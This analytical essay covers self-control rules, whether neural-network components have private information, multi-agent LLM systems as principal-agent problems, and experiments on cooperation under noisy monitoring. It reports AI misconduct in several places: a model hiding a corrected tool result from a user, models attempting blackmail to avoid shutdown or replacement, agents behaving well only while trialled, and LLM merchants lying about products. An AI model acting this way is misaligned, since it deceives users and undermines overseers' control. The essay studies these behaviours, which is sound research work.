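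Later selves then judge whether she kept her rule. They judge that she did with probability p if she resisted and with probability q if she gave in. If they judge that she broke it, they give in for a while. The temptation is only 0.25, but the threatened relapse also feels only a quarter as bad as it is. The relapse therefore has to lower later selves' payoffs by as much as a punishment lowered the two modules' payoffs, and the average payoff is again **2 − (1 − p)/(p − q)**.

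Suppose she follows a flexible rule with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. After giving in, she can nearly always find an acceptable excuse. A relapse has to last about ten days to deter giving in, and one starts by mistake every tenth day, so her average payoff is 1, half of what she could have had.

A bright line might raise p to 0.98 and lower q to 0.05. Suppose it also forbids worthwhile exceptions that the flexible rule would allow, which lowers her payoff by an average of 0.3 a day. Her payoff is then 2 − 0.3 − 0.02/0.93, or about 1.68. The threatened relapse can be much milder, lasting less than a day on average. This assumes that exceptional occasions tempt her no more than ordinary ones. If they tempted her four times as much, the relapse would have to be four times as severe, but her payoff under the bright line would still be about 1.61.

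The flexible rule can win in several ways:

- **Weaker excuses.** With p still at 0.9, the flexible rule does better if q is below about 0.59. Later selves would have to recognize a lapse at least two times in five.
- **More valuable exceptions.** With the original p and q, the flexible rule does better if the exceptions are worth more than about 0.98 a day.
- **Less present bias.** The two rules are about equally good at a β of 0.30. Above that, the flexible rule wins, and from 1/3 upwards giving in no longer feels better in the first place.

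A rule can allow exceptions and still work well if the exceptions are hard to fake. "No cigarettes except on my birthday" is almost as clear as "no cigarettes", but "no cigarettes except when I'm under stress" is not.

### Bright lines when everyone can see the lapse

*Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) offers a reason for bright lines that does not depend on ambiguity. In its model, a present-biased consumer chooses how much of an addictive good to consume in each period. Her past consumption builds up a stock, a fixed proportion of which decays each period. A larger stock makes her worse off but makes further consumption more attractive. Her self in each period sees the stock exactly and bases its choice on the stock alone.

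A bright line in this model is a level where the stock stays if nothing disturbs it. If the stock falls slightly below the line, it rises back towards it, but if it goes slightly above, it keeps rising until it settles at a higher level. For example, with a line at 10, a stock of 9.9 would return to 10, while a stock of 10.1 might climb to 40.

Without a bright line, a stock that rises slightly too high eventually falls back, so later selves in effect forgive a small excess. Today's self then has little reason to hold back. Dong proves that a sufficiently patient consumer without a bright line always ends up consuming too much.

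"Excessively" here means more than a comparable consumer without present bias would choose. The two give the future as a whole the same weight but spread it differently over time. If the person with present bias has β = 1/4 and δ = 0.9, the comparable consumer has a discount factor of about 0.69. That consumer is already quite impatient, so consuming even more is a substantial failure.

Crossing a bright line leads to permanently higher consumption, and this threat keeps a consumer who starts at or below the line from crossing it. The threat does not help someone whose past consumption has already taken her above the line. Dong also shows that, under fairly mild conditions, for every equilibrium without a bright line there is an equilibrium with one that is at least as good for every self, as long as the stock starts near or above the line. The consumer has to foresee her own present bias.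 In a version of the model with a simple quadratic utility function, someone who wrongly expects to have no present bias in future never adopts a bright line.

The threat can also cause too much restraint. If δ is high enough relative to the present bias, some equilibria hold consumption below what a person without present bias would choose. Rules can also become too strict in Bénabou and Tirole's model, but there the person fears a lower opinion of herself rather than a lasting relapse.

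Even a tiny craving can break a moderate line, a weakness that lines at abstinence don't share. At a moderate line where behaviour jumps, the consumer must be exactly indifferent between staying and bingeing. If she preferred to binge, she would already have crossed the line. If she strictly preferred to stay, a later self that found the stock slightly too high would cut back to the line, so the threat of a relapse would not be credible. A craving that unexpectedly makes consumption even slightly more attractive for one period is therefore enough to make her binge.

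A consumer who abstains can strictly prefer to keep abstaining. Once she has consumed anything, no later self can return the stock to exactly zero, so the threat is credible even without indifference. A small enough craving then generally won't break the rule, though a large one may. Such a rule exists if the consumer has an intermediate degree of present bias and the good is so harmful that she would abstain without present bias. Dong suggests that this robustness may explain why over 90 per cent of addiction treatment programmes in the United States are based on abstinence.

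The argument is hard to apply to recovering addicts. In the model, the stock shrinks by a fixed proportion, so it never reaches zero, and any stock just above zero grows again. Taken literally, the model implies that an abstinence line can protect only someone who has never used the substance. To apply it to a recovering alcoholic, we would have to assume that a small enough stock counts as zero, but then a later self might be able to undo a small lapse.

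In this model, every self sees the stock exactly, so no excuse can hide a lapse. The result supports bright lines independently of Bénabou and Tirole's argument. Real selves may face both problems, because a moderate drinker often has only a rough idea of how much she has drunk over the past month, while an abstainer knows more precisely.

### What follows a lapse

The models also differ in how long a relapse lasts. In Dong's model, the shift to higher consumption is permanent. Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015) studied how personal rules help people with present bias save money. According to Dong, they considered only rules that survive renegotiation and found that, under the harshest possible punishment, a deviation leads to a binge of at most two periods.

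The illustration above suggests one reason a short binge could be a credible punishment. After a violation, a self that gives in for one day and expects tomorrow's self to return to the rule feels better off by about 0.25 than if it returned at once, so it has no wish to skip the punishment. A ten-day relapse would feel worse to it than an immediate return, so it would prefer to skip that punishment.

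Dong argues that a permanent shift better fits the persistent effects of lapses in addiction. Clinical observations suggest that small lapses can have large consequences. Baumeister, Heatherton and Tice, whom Bénabou and Tirole cite, describe "lapse-activated snowballing", in which a minor violation leads to a collapse of self-control. They add that zero-tolerance messages such as "Just Say No" campaigns often backfire severely for this reason. Ainslie reports that patients can have intense urges even after years of abstinence, and that minor disturbances can set off impulsive behaviour again.

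These observations describe a pattern but don't measure how often one lapse leads to a full relapse, or how long the relapse lasts. They also don't establish the cause. A bad week at work might lead somebody to take a first drink and then a second, even if she had no rule to break. The physical effects of a drink may also increase the craving for another, even if the drinker's beliefs about herself don't change.

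It is also hard to compare people who aim for abstinence with people who aim for moderation. Some may choose abstinence because they are more severely dependent or because moderation has already failed, and they might relapse more often even if abstinence was the better rule for them. The popularity of abstinence-based programmes reflects what clinics offer, so it doesn't show how well those programmes work.

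A trial could randomly assign people to abstinence, to a precise moderate daily limit, or to a moderate limit that allows exceptions for special occasions. If ambiguity is the main problem, the precise limit should work nearly as well as abstinence. If moderate limits are fragile for the reason Dong gives, both moderate groups should relapse more often than the abstinence group after small, unexpected cravings.

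## Do the components of a neural network have private information?

Researchers can record and change every number that passes between the components of an artificial neural network, so they can find out directly what each component could learn about the others. A smoker's past and present selves are much harder to inspect, because she has to infer from memory what an earlier self was like, and nobody can look inside her head to check. But it is less clear that the network's components want different things, or want anything at all.

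A neural network consists of simple units that combine numbers using adjustable *weights*. Most language models, which predict the next piece of a text, are *transformers*, a type of network with many layers of such units. A component can be a single unit, a whole layer or a group of units that together perform some task. To face the monitoring problem of the running game, it would have to pass four tests:

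1. Does it hold information that other components lack?
2. Does it have an objective of its own?
3. Could it gain by concealing what it knows or did?
4. Can others respond later to what it did, and does that prospect affect its behaviour?

The two modules that share a robot's processor pass all four tests if they can detect each other's hoarding only through private sensors. A smoke detector passes only the test of private information. Nothing else in the house has its reading, but it would gain nothing by staying silent.

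### What one layer can read from another

A transformer divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the stream contains little more than the token's identity. Each layer adds to it, and the network predicts the next token from what the stream contains after the last layer.

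Information moves through this memory only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Whatever a layer writes is available to all later layers at the same token. A mechanism called *attention* lets the network use what it computed for earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

When a network processes the word "animal" in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", none of its components can use the word "webs", because the design masks later tokens. At the last word, a middle layer may identify the animal as a spider. Later layers can use this result, but earlier layers have already processed that word. The result can reach them only if it affects the next token the model writes, which the model then reads as input. That token carries far less information than the residual stream that produced it.

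Later layers therefore hold information that earlier layers lack. Earlier layers can't keep their results out of the shared memory in the same way, but later layers may misread those results. The stream has a limited number of dimensions, and according to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network represents more features than the stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If the directions for two features are 60 degrees apart, a component that measures the first feature gets a reading of 0.5 when only the first is present, at half strength, and also when only the second is present, at full strength. With thousands of dimensions, most directions can be much closer to perpendicular, and only a few features are active at once, so the errors are usually smaller.

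In the earlier models, chance made the signals noisy. Here the same text produces practically the same stream every time, and a component misreads it because two different states look alike. The practical effect may be similar, but the bounds on channel capacity concern how well a limited signal can deter defection, so they apply only if the components have some reason to defect.

### Content that many components can read

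Gurnee and colleagues found that part of the stream is widely readable. They were testing *global workspace theory*, a neuroscience theory that specialized processes in the brain share a small amount of information through a common space that many other processes can read.

To look for something similar in language models, they estimated how a small change in the stream at each layer affects the model's tendency to produce each token in its vocabulary, immediately or later. Averaging these estimates over 1,000 prompts gave them a direction in the stream for each token. They call the combinations of a few such directions the *J-space*. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

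In the prompt about webs, the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required such an unspoken step, replacing the step gave the corresponding new answer 70 per cent of the time.

Another experiment tested whether different processes read the same content. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, this kind of replacement succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

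The weights also seem to favour this shared content. A layer in the middle of the network amplifies J-space directions from the layer before it up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some *attention heads*, the parts that carry information between tokens, seem to specialize in passing on this content. When the researchers planted a concept in the stream and asked the model what it had detected, it named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. When they switched off the most specialized 1 per cent of heads, the rate fell to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

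The J-space is thus fairly close to a public signal for later layers. But it is small, with only about 25 directions active at a time, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the stream. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point.

Some processes rely on information outside the J-space. When the model continued a text whose lines were about 46 characters long, it broke its own lines at roughly the right width. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and trying to change a number there had no effect on where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same change altered the answer from 46 to 65. The line-breaking process had already been using the count, but the count became available for an answer only when the question required it.

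The line count comes closest to private information between components. It resembles the example of the shoppers who couldn't say why they had chosen a pair of stockings. No part benefited from the lack of access in either case, and the model supplied the count as soon as a question required it.

The method finds only concepts named by a single token, so some content that seems private may be widely available in a form the method misses. Gurnee and colleagues also don't show that the processing outside the J-space happens in separate modules. And the researchers were studying their own company's models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the work changed partly in response to their queries. This outside scrutiny is useful, but it doesn't replace independent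 replication.

### Training traces every fault, but nothing chooses to comply

Whether a component has an objective depends partly on whether the network is being trained or used. During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed.

The usual training method, *backpropagation*, calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Suppose two units pass the values 3 and 4 to an output unit, which doubles the first and adds the second. The output is 10, but the correct answer is 8, so the squared error is 4. Backpropagation works backwards from this error.

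1. If the output rose slightly, the squared error would rise 4 times as much (twice the difference of 2).
2. The output changes twice as fast as the first unit's value and exactly as fast as the second's. The first unit therefore receives an error signal of 4 × 2 = 8 and the second one of 4 × 1 = 4.
3. Each unit's signal, multiplied by the input that arrives through one of its weights, shows how to change that weight.

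Backpropagation sends every unit its own signal, calculated exactly from the connections between that unit and the output. It traces faults far better than the modules' late runs or their diagnostic program.

But the signal does not specify how much of the error each unit should correct. Lowering the first unit's value by 1 would correct the output, and so would lowering the second's by 2. Making both changes would lower the output to 6, leaving it too low by as much as it is now too high. Each signal describes the effect of a small change to one value while everything else stays the same, which is one reason training usually proceeds in small steps.

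An even more important difference from the running game is that a unit, unlike a module, needs no incentive, because the training algorithm changes its weights directly. The unit can't refuse the change or prefer a larger loss. Describing the units as facing a team problem, since they all share one loss, would still treat the loss as something they care about.

When the model is in use, its weights are fixed, so each component computes the same function of its inputs whatever happens afterwards. Later layers respond to what earlier ones wrote, and the effects can return to an earlier layer through the tokens the model writes. But that layer's original output would have been the same if nothing had responded. The component fails the test of later responses because the prospect of a response can't affect what it does.

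A whole model may still conceal things from people. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct one without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues found the word "secret" in the J-space immediately after the wrong result appeared. The network represented the replacement in the form that its own components read most widely. So even good evidence that a model deceives its users would not show that its components deceive one another.

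### What it means to call a network a game

Several researchers have formally described neural networks as games. In *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, Balduzzi (2016) treats each unit in a network of *rectifiers* as a player whose action is its choice of weights. Rectifiers pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero. A unit whose total is negative is inactive for that example, so it contributes nothing to the output, receives no error signal and doesn't change its weights. Balduzzi calls this a *gated game* because only active players incur a loss.

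The analysis measures how well each player learns by its *regret*, which is its average loss minus the average loss it would have had with the best fixed choice of weights, counting only the examples for which it was active. If every player's regret approaches zero, their play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player could lower its average loss by switching to one fixed action while the others behaved as before. Balduzzi uses this to show how fast such networks approach a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss.

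This result is about how well learning algorithms work. It gives no evidence that units have separate aims, because Balduzzi defines every unit's loss as the loss of the whole network. A permanently inactive unit has no regret, but a unit can't use inactivity to avoid responsibility because, as Balduzzi points out, players do not control when they are inactive. An inactive unit also gains nothing from being inactive.

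Regret also leaves out the threat that sustains cooperation in a repeated game. It compares what a player got with what it could have got if the others had behaved the same way. In the running game, a module that cooperates with a grim-trigger partner gets 2 per period. It would have got 3 if it had hoarded and the partner had still cooperated, so its regret is 1. But hoarding would have ended the partner's cooperation. Two modules that learned to eliminate this kind of regret would hoard nearly all the time.

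The analyst also chooses where to draw the boundaries between players. Balduzzi (2015), in *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning*, notes that the players can be units, layers or entire networks. This flexibility is useful for analysing algorithms, but it means that modelling layers as players in a game is not evidence that they are separate agents, just as the pizza committee was not evidence of separate mechanisms in someone's head.

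Neary (2026), in *Neural networks and games*, proves an exact equivalence for a much simpler network. In a symmetric binary Hopfield network, each unit is in state +1 or −1, and any two connected units influence each other equally. A unit sums its neighbours' states, each multiplied by the strength of the connection, adds its own bias, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. Each change lowers a quantity called energy, until no unit would change. Engineers can use these stable states as memories, which the network recovers from damaged versions.

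Neary shows that these networks are equivalent to certain games with two actions per player. Each game has a *potential*, a single function of a certain form that rises by exactly as much as a player gains from changing its action. The network's energy is the negative of the potential, an update is a player's best response to the others' actions, and a stable state is an equilibrium.

The running game is one of these games, with +1 standing for cooperating and −1 for hoarding. A module gains 1 by hoarding, whatever the other does, so the corresponding network has two unconnected units, each with a bias of −1/2. Both settle at −1, which is mutual hoarding. The equivalence leaves out the 3 that each module would gain from the other's cooperation, because it doesn't affect which action either would choose. The network therefore represents each module's incentive to hoard but not the benefit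 of mutual cooperation.

Neary notes a related difference from ordinary game design. A designer who stores memories needs them to be equilibria but has no reason to care whether they are good for the players. The design can also produce equilibria that nobody intended. In a four-unit example, the designer wants to store only two patterns, one with every unit at +1 and one with every unit at −1, but a mixed pattern is also stable. If the network starts one unit away from the all-negative pattern, it recovers that pattern only half the time and otherwise settles on the mixed one. Every unit is still following its update rule, so this is not a failure of cooperation.

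Neither theorem covers a transformer. Balduzzi's applies to networks built from rectifiers and a few related operations. Neary's requires connections that work equally in both directions, but a transformer's connections run only forwards.

A third approach assigns units credit rather than strategies. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (Stier, Gianini and colleagues, 2018) measures how accurate a network is with different groups of its units switched on, then calculates each unit's *Shapley value*, its average contribution to accuracy across every possible order of adding the units. Removing the units with the lowest values preserved accuracy better than removing those with the smallest weights. The method can help engineers find useless units, but it doesn't show that units have private information, since we could also calculate Shapley values for the parts of a bicycle.

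### How parts could come to have separate aims

The case for separate aims is strongest when engineers train parts on different losses. Balduzzi's examples include *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network produces fakes, such as images, and has a lower loss when a second network mistakes them for real photographs. The second network has a lower loss when it detects the fakes.

During training, this pair nearly passes all four tests. The two losses conflict, the generator's loss falls when the flaws in its images are harder to detect, and training changes the detector in response to the fakes it missed. But standard training adjusts the generator against the current detector, without accounting for how the detector will improve, so there is still nothing like deterrence.

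Engineers can also combine finished parts. Suppose different companies trained a delivery robot's route planner and its battery manager, and a third company connected the two. Each part would behave as if it had its own objective, and the planner might score better on speed if it understated how much charge a route would need. Training both parts together on a single loss might reduce the conflict. Whether a part would learn to understate its needs is an open question, but an engineer could check that the objectives conflict.

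The idea that competing aims could develop inside a network with a single loss is more speculative. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "leverage" appeared in the J-space, but so did "fake". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the directions that represented recognition of a test.

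These results show that one network can contain representations that push its behaviour in opposite directions, somewhat like the animal's hunger and fear circuits. But the network need not have two aims for this to happen. A person may also behave differently once she realizes that a wallet on the pavement belongs to a hidden-camera show, and her realization is not a second agent with its own goals.

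A component could pass all four tests inside such a network only if training produced a circuit that preserves its own influence, perhaps by withholding information that would cause training to weaken it. This is conjecture. The circuit would have to represent how training would change it, act on that representation, and survive repeated changes aimed at reducing a loss it shares with every other component. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments provide no evidence of such a circuit.

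### Systems built from several language-model agents

The situation is different when each component is a language model that can plan and use tools. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) consider systems in which a supervising model divides a task among other models and combines their answers. They compare the supervisor to an employer, or *principal*, whose workers know things she doesn't and may have different goals from hers.

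They give three reasons why the supervisor lacks information:

- **Limited context.** Each agent works from its own instructions, documents and tool results, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.
- **Opaque weights.** Even if the supervisor could read another agent's weights, it couldn't easily work out what they would make the agent do.
- **Hidden reasoning.** An agent may not reveal the steps behind its answer, and the explanation it gives may not match them.

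Engineers could give the supervisor access to everything, but Rauba and colleagues argue that some computation would remain hard to interpret, and that a supervisor that had to read everything would lose most of the benefit of delegating. The second point seems stronger. If ten agents each read a thousand pages, a supervisor that checks all their work has to read ten thousand. But as in the model of costly observation, occasional checks can be enough if the agents have something to lose.

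Agents with different aims could then exploit what the supervisor can't see. Suppose one agent has to check a hundred invoices but checks only ten and reports that all are correct. Economists call this *moral hazard*, a problem of hidden actions. If an agent instead behaves well during a trial to get more freedom from its operators and then misuses it, the problem is *adverse selection*, which comes from hidden characteristics. Rauba and colleagues argue that these two concepts already cover what AI safety researchers call covert and deferred subversion.

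The evidence for hidden information is stronger than the evidence for divergent aims. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These simulations mainly concern conflicts between a model and people, so they don't establish that a model given part of a larger task will work against its supervisor. Agents that are all copies of one model with the same instructions might share an aim and differ only in what information they have.

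Rauba and colleagues also argue that such agents can be treated as rational because developers train them to optimize an objective. By that reasoning, every unit in a network would be a rational player too, since training adjusts each one to reduce a loss, but units are not rational players. More relevantly, a language-model agent can read about a threatened consequence and change its plan, which a single unit with fixed weights cannot do.

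The remaining difficulty is finding something such an agent could lose. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a mine owner can't see how hard a worker digs but can see whether he finds gold. A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to make an effort, but a large enough bonus for finding gold gives him one. A language-model agent has no obvious equivalent of wages, and Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a contract with one would be. They suggest studying reputations, audits triggered by unusual behaviour and rewards for good results.

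Any of these could affect an agent's training. But an agent that handles one subtask and then stops is in the same position as Monday's self, so a later loss of trust can restrain it only if it acts as though it cares about what happens afterwards. An agent that keeps a memory and meets the same partners again is a better candidate for the running game, provided its behaviour changes when the others can respond.

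## How do people and language models cooperate when they see each other's moves through noise?

Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents with a memory and regular partners would cooperate when the evidence is noisy. Economists have run such experiments with people since at least 2009, and computer scientists have recently begun related ones with language models.

The experiments vary four things that are easy to confuse. Suppose one of the robot's modules is set to release its spare processor time. In an *execution error*, a software fault makes it keep the time instead. In an *observation error*, it releases the time, but the other module's sensor registers that it didn't. In a *false report*, a program that passes readings along reverses a correct one. With *limited memory*, the observing module loses a correct reading after a few runs because it has no room to store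 it.

An execution error does harm, and everyone who sees the actual move sees the same thing. After an observation error, neither module has lost processor time, but the two may have different records of what happened. The remedies differ too. Independent sensor errors tend to cancel out over many readings, but copies of a false report add no evidence to the original.

### People wait before they punish

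*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied execution errors. In a laboratory at Harvard, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, a pair continued with probability 7/8, which corresponds to δ, and otherwise both players got new partners. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment.

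In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw the resulting moves and learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had, so they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was accidental or deliberate.

When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. In the other three treatments, which had cooperative equilibria, they cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time. A small amount of noise did not visibly reduce cooperation. With a benefit of 8 points, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 59 per cent with an error rate of 1/8.

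People were also slower to punish when errors were possible. After a partner's first defection, they cooperated in the next round 63 to 77 per cent of the time in the noisy treatments with cooperative equilibria, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leniency. Once cooperation had broken down, players tried it again in 18 to 33 per cent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 per cent without errors. This difference is much less clear because the ranges overlap.

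The researchers then estimated which strategies best explained the players' moves. Few people seemed to use tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The most common cooperative strategies were to punish for one or two rounds after two defections, or to stop cooperating permanently after two or three defections. About 65 per cent of players used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28 per cent in games without errors. No strategy accounted for more than 30 per cent of players in any treatment. A substantial number of players in every treatment always defected, even where this earned low payoffs.

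A calculation with the experiment's payoffs shows why leniency helps. In the treatment with a benefit of 8 points and an error rate of 1/8, two players who always tried to cooperate would average 5.25 points per round. Even so, 23 per cent of rounds would be bad, meaning that at least one of the two moves turned out to be a defection. Suppose both players try to cooperate until they have seen a certain number of bad rounds in a row, and then defect forever. Defecting once on purpose saves a player 1.5 points on average, so the expected later loss must be larger than that to deter this.

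| Bad rounds in a row before both give up | Average payoff per round | Later loss from defecting after a clean round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 4.27 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.01 | 0.7 |

The strictest rule deters defection far more than necessary and loses over half of the possible payoff to false alarms. Waiting for a second bad round before punishing recovers most of this loss and still makes defection unprofitable. Waiting for a third is too lenient, because a selfish player would then defect after every clean round.

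Some of the strategies people used are too lenient by this standard. Against a partner who punishes for one round after two defections in a row, a player who has just cooperated gains 1.5 points by defecting once and loses only about 0.4 later. Cooperation in the laboratory therefore probably depended partly on people not exploiting lenient partners. Fudenberg and colleagues think that players had not fully learned how others were playing. The researchers also had players divide money with a stranger and fill in a questionnaire, and concluded that leniency came mainly from strategic concerns rather than kindness. The two findings are compatible if people saw that they would lose points by punishing accidents but did not see how easily they could exploit a lenient partner.

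FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in an online atlas of replications lists one successful replication, which Camerer and colleagues published in 2016. They judged success by whether the result was again statistically significant in the same direction.

In the theory's terms, this was imperfect public monitoring with a separate signal for each player, so both players always knew whose move had gone wrong. The results don't show what people do when either player could have caused a bad signal, or when each player sees a different signal. In other laboratory experiments, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) studied noisier public signals, and Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring.

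### How noisy are language models' own moves?

A language model may behave erratically even if nobody reverses its moves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares the play of five models in ten-round games with the nearest of several standard strategies. The share of moves that don't fit ranges from about 7 per cent for Grok 4.20 and a Qwen3 model to 21 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The error rate of 12.5 per cent in the main treatments with people lies within this range. But the moves that don't fit aren't necessarily errors, because some may follow a sensible strategy that isn't on the list.

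*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) adds noise to agents' moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, again to represent execution errors. Few experiments seem to give each language-model agent its own noisy reading of the other's moves, like the modules with private sensors. The next three experiments make the evidence about other agents' conduct incomplete or unreliable in other ways.

### Gossip as a public signal

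*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a donation game. In each round, agents are paired at random, and one agent in each pair decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't reward or punish the donor directly. In the baseline, the two agents know exactly what the donor did, but nobody else finds out, including the donor's later partners. In the other condition, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

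The researchers tested eight models, with five runs of each condition. They told the agents to pursue their own long-term interest, with a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows how often donors gave in the version without a fixed last round, with standard errors for the runs with gossip.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% ± 2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% ± 1 |
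| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% ± 22 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% ± 3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% ± 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% ± 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% ± 24 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% ± 2 |

Cooperation rose in all eight models, starting from zero in six of them. The large standard errors for three models suggest that some runs cooperated much more than others, as we would expect if both cooperation and defection can sustain themselves. The runs were also short, with each agent making about four decisions as donor.

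The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the last four in the table) mostly defected when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, as the unravelling argument predicts, while some chat models continued to cooperate. Cooperation generally increased with the discount factor. These responses to incentives suggest that the reasoning models don't cooperate merely out of politeness. They may have learned the right answer from game theory textbooks, though, and that knowledge might not carry over to situations unlike a textbook game.

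Agents sometimes praised a defector or criticized a cooperator, so the public signal was imperfect. These errors arose spontaneously, and the comparison doesn't show how much noise cooperation can withstand. In a separate test of false reports, two agents always defected, praised each other and accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two colluders. The ordinary agents could check the gossip against their own experience, which many components of a single agent couldn't do.

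Gossip also did more than transmit information. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents which number meant approval. Even then, several models cooperated less than with full messages. The theory requires only an agreed code for "cooperated" and "defected". The models seem to have needed words to help them agree on what deserved punishment, so shared norms, rather than better monitoring, probably explain part of the effect in the table.

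### False reports that also change the move

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) used a stag hunt, a game in which players can hunt a stag together or catch a hare alone. A hare was always worth 2. The stag was worth 4 to each agent that hunted it if enough agents did, and nothing otherwise. Agents chose one after another, and each saw what the earlier ones had reported.

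The researchers secretly reversed the choices of selected agents. If such an agent chose the stag, the others read that it had chosen the hare, with an invented justification, and the computer counted its choice as the hare. The manipulation therefore combined a false report of the agent's choice with an execution error.

Each of seven models played in groups of two, three or five copies of itself, for up to four rounds. Liu and colleagues don't give the total number of runs, but one of their analyses covers 2,852 decisions. In the main setting, a group succeeded if at least three of its five agents hunted the stag. The table shows how often groups succeeded, judged first by the agents' original choices and then by the choices after reversal.

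| Agents whose choices the computer reversed | Success by original choices | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the fall from 97 to 12 per cent comes directly from the reversals rather than from a loss of trust. If all five agents choose the stag and the computer reverses four of those choices, only one agent is left to hunt it. The agents' own choices changed much less, though an agent that had seen only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag than one that had seen only hare reports. But this is a correlation, and the researchers had no five-agent groups without reversals for comparison.

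The agents may have trusted one another too much. With four choices reversed, the remaining honest agent averaged only 1.44 per round, when always choosing the hare would have earned it 2. Responding leniently to bad news works well when the news is usually a false alarm, but here the news correctly predicted that the hunt would fail.

This experiment provides little evidence about deterrence. The agents had no temptation to defect on a successful hunt and were instructed to help the group coordinate on the best outcome, which is close to a team problem. To isolate the effect of false reports, an experimenter would have to change what the agents read while still carrying out the choices they originally made. Liu and colleagues leave that test to future work.

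### Complaints that are sometimes mistaken

Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, 2026) used a simulated marketplace to test whether noisy complaints could deter lying. Language-model merchants wrote product listings and could attract buyers by inventing features. The platform couldn't check the claims and saw only complaints, which some misled buyers didn't make and some satisfied buyers made by mistake. It lowered the rating of merchants with too many complaints, which reduced their sales.

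The platform ignored complaints up to a rate of about 7.5 per cent, somewhat above the 5 per cent that an honest merchant could expect. This tolerance resembles the leniency of the people in the laboratory. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty for every complaint. The tolerance left room for a little undetected lying, but models that the researchers told to exploit it invented 47 to 77 per cent of the features they added, far more than the platform would overlook.

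To find out whether the penalty changed the merchants' behaviour, Yang and colleagues ran markets of 30 merchants for six rounds, with thirty different markets for each of four models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash). They compared four conditions:

1. Merchants faced no penalty.
2. They faced no penalty but received a general note asking them to reflect.
3. They faced the penalty and received the same general note.
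4. They faced the penalty, and after their rating fell they received a note telling them to reconsider what might have reduced their rating and sales.

Merchants lied nearly the same amount in the first three conditions. In the fourth, when merchants also kept the lesson in memory, the share of added features that were false was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in the second condition for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants became honest out of self-interest. But no merchants received the specific note without a penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lost sales from the effect of the note's wording.

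The failure of the penalty on its own matters more for the theory. A rational merchant would connect its lost sales with its earlier lies, but these models mostly didn't until a note told them to look for a connection. Deterrence works only if consequences depend on conduct and the agent recognizes that they do. Game theory usually assumes this recognition. As in other principal-agent arrangements, the platform monitored the merchants, who didn't monitor one another.

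### Do these results depend on the prompt?

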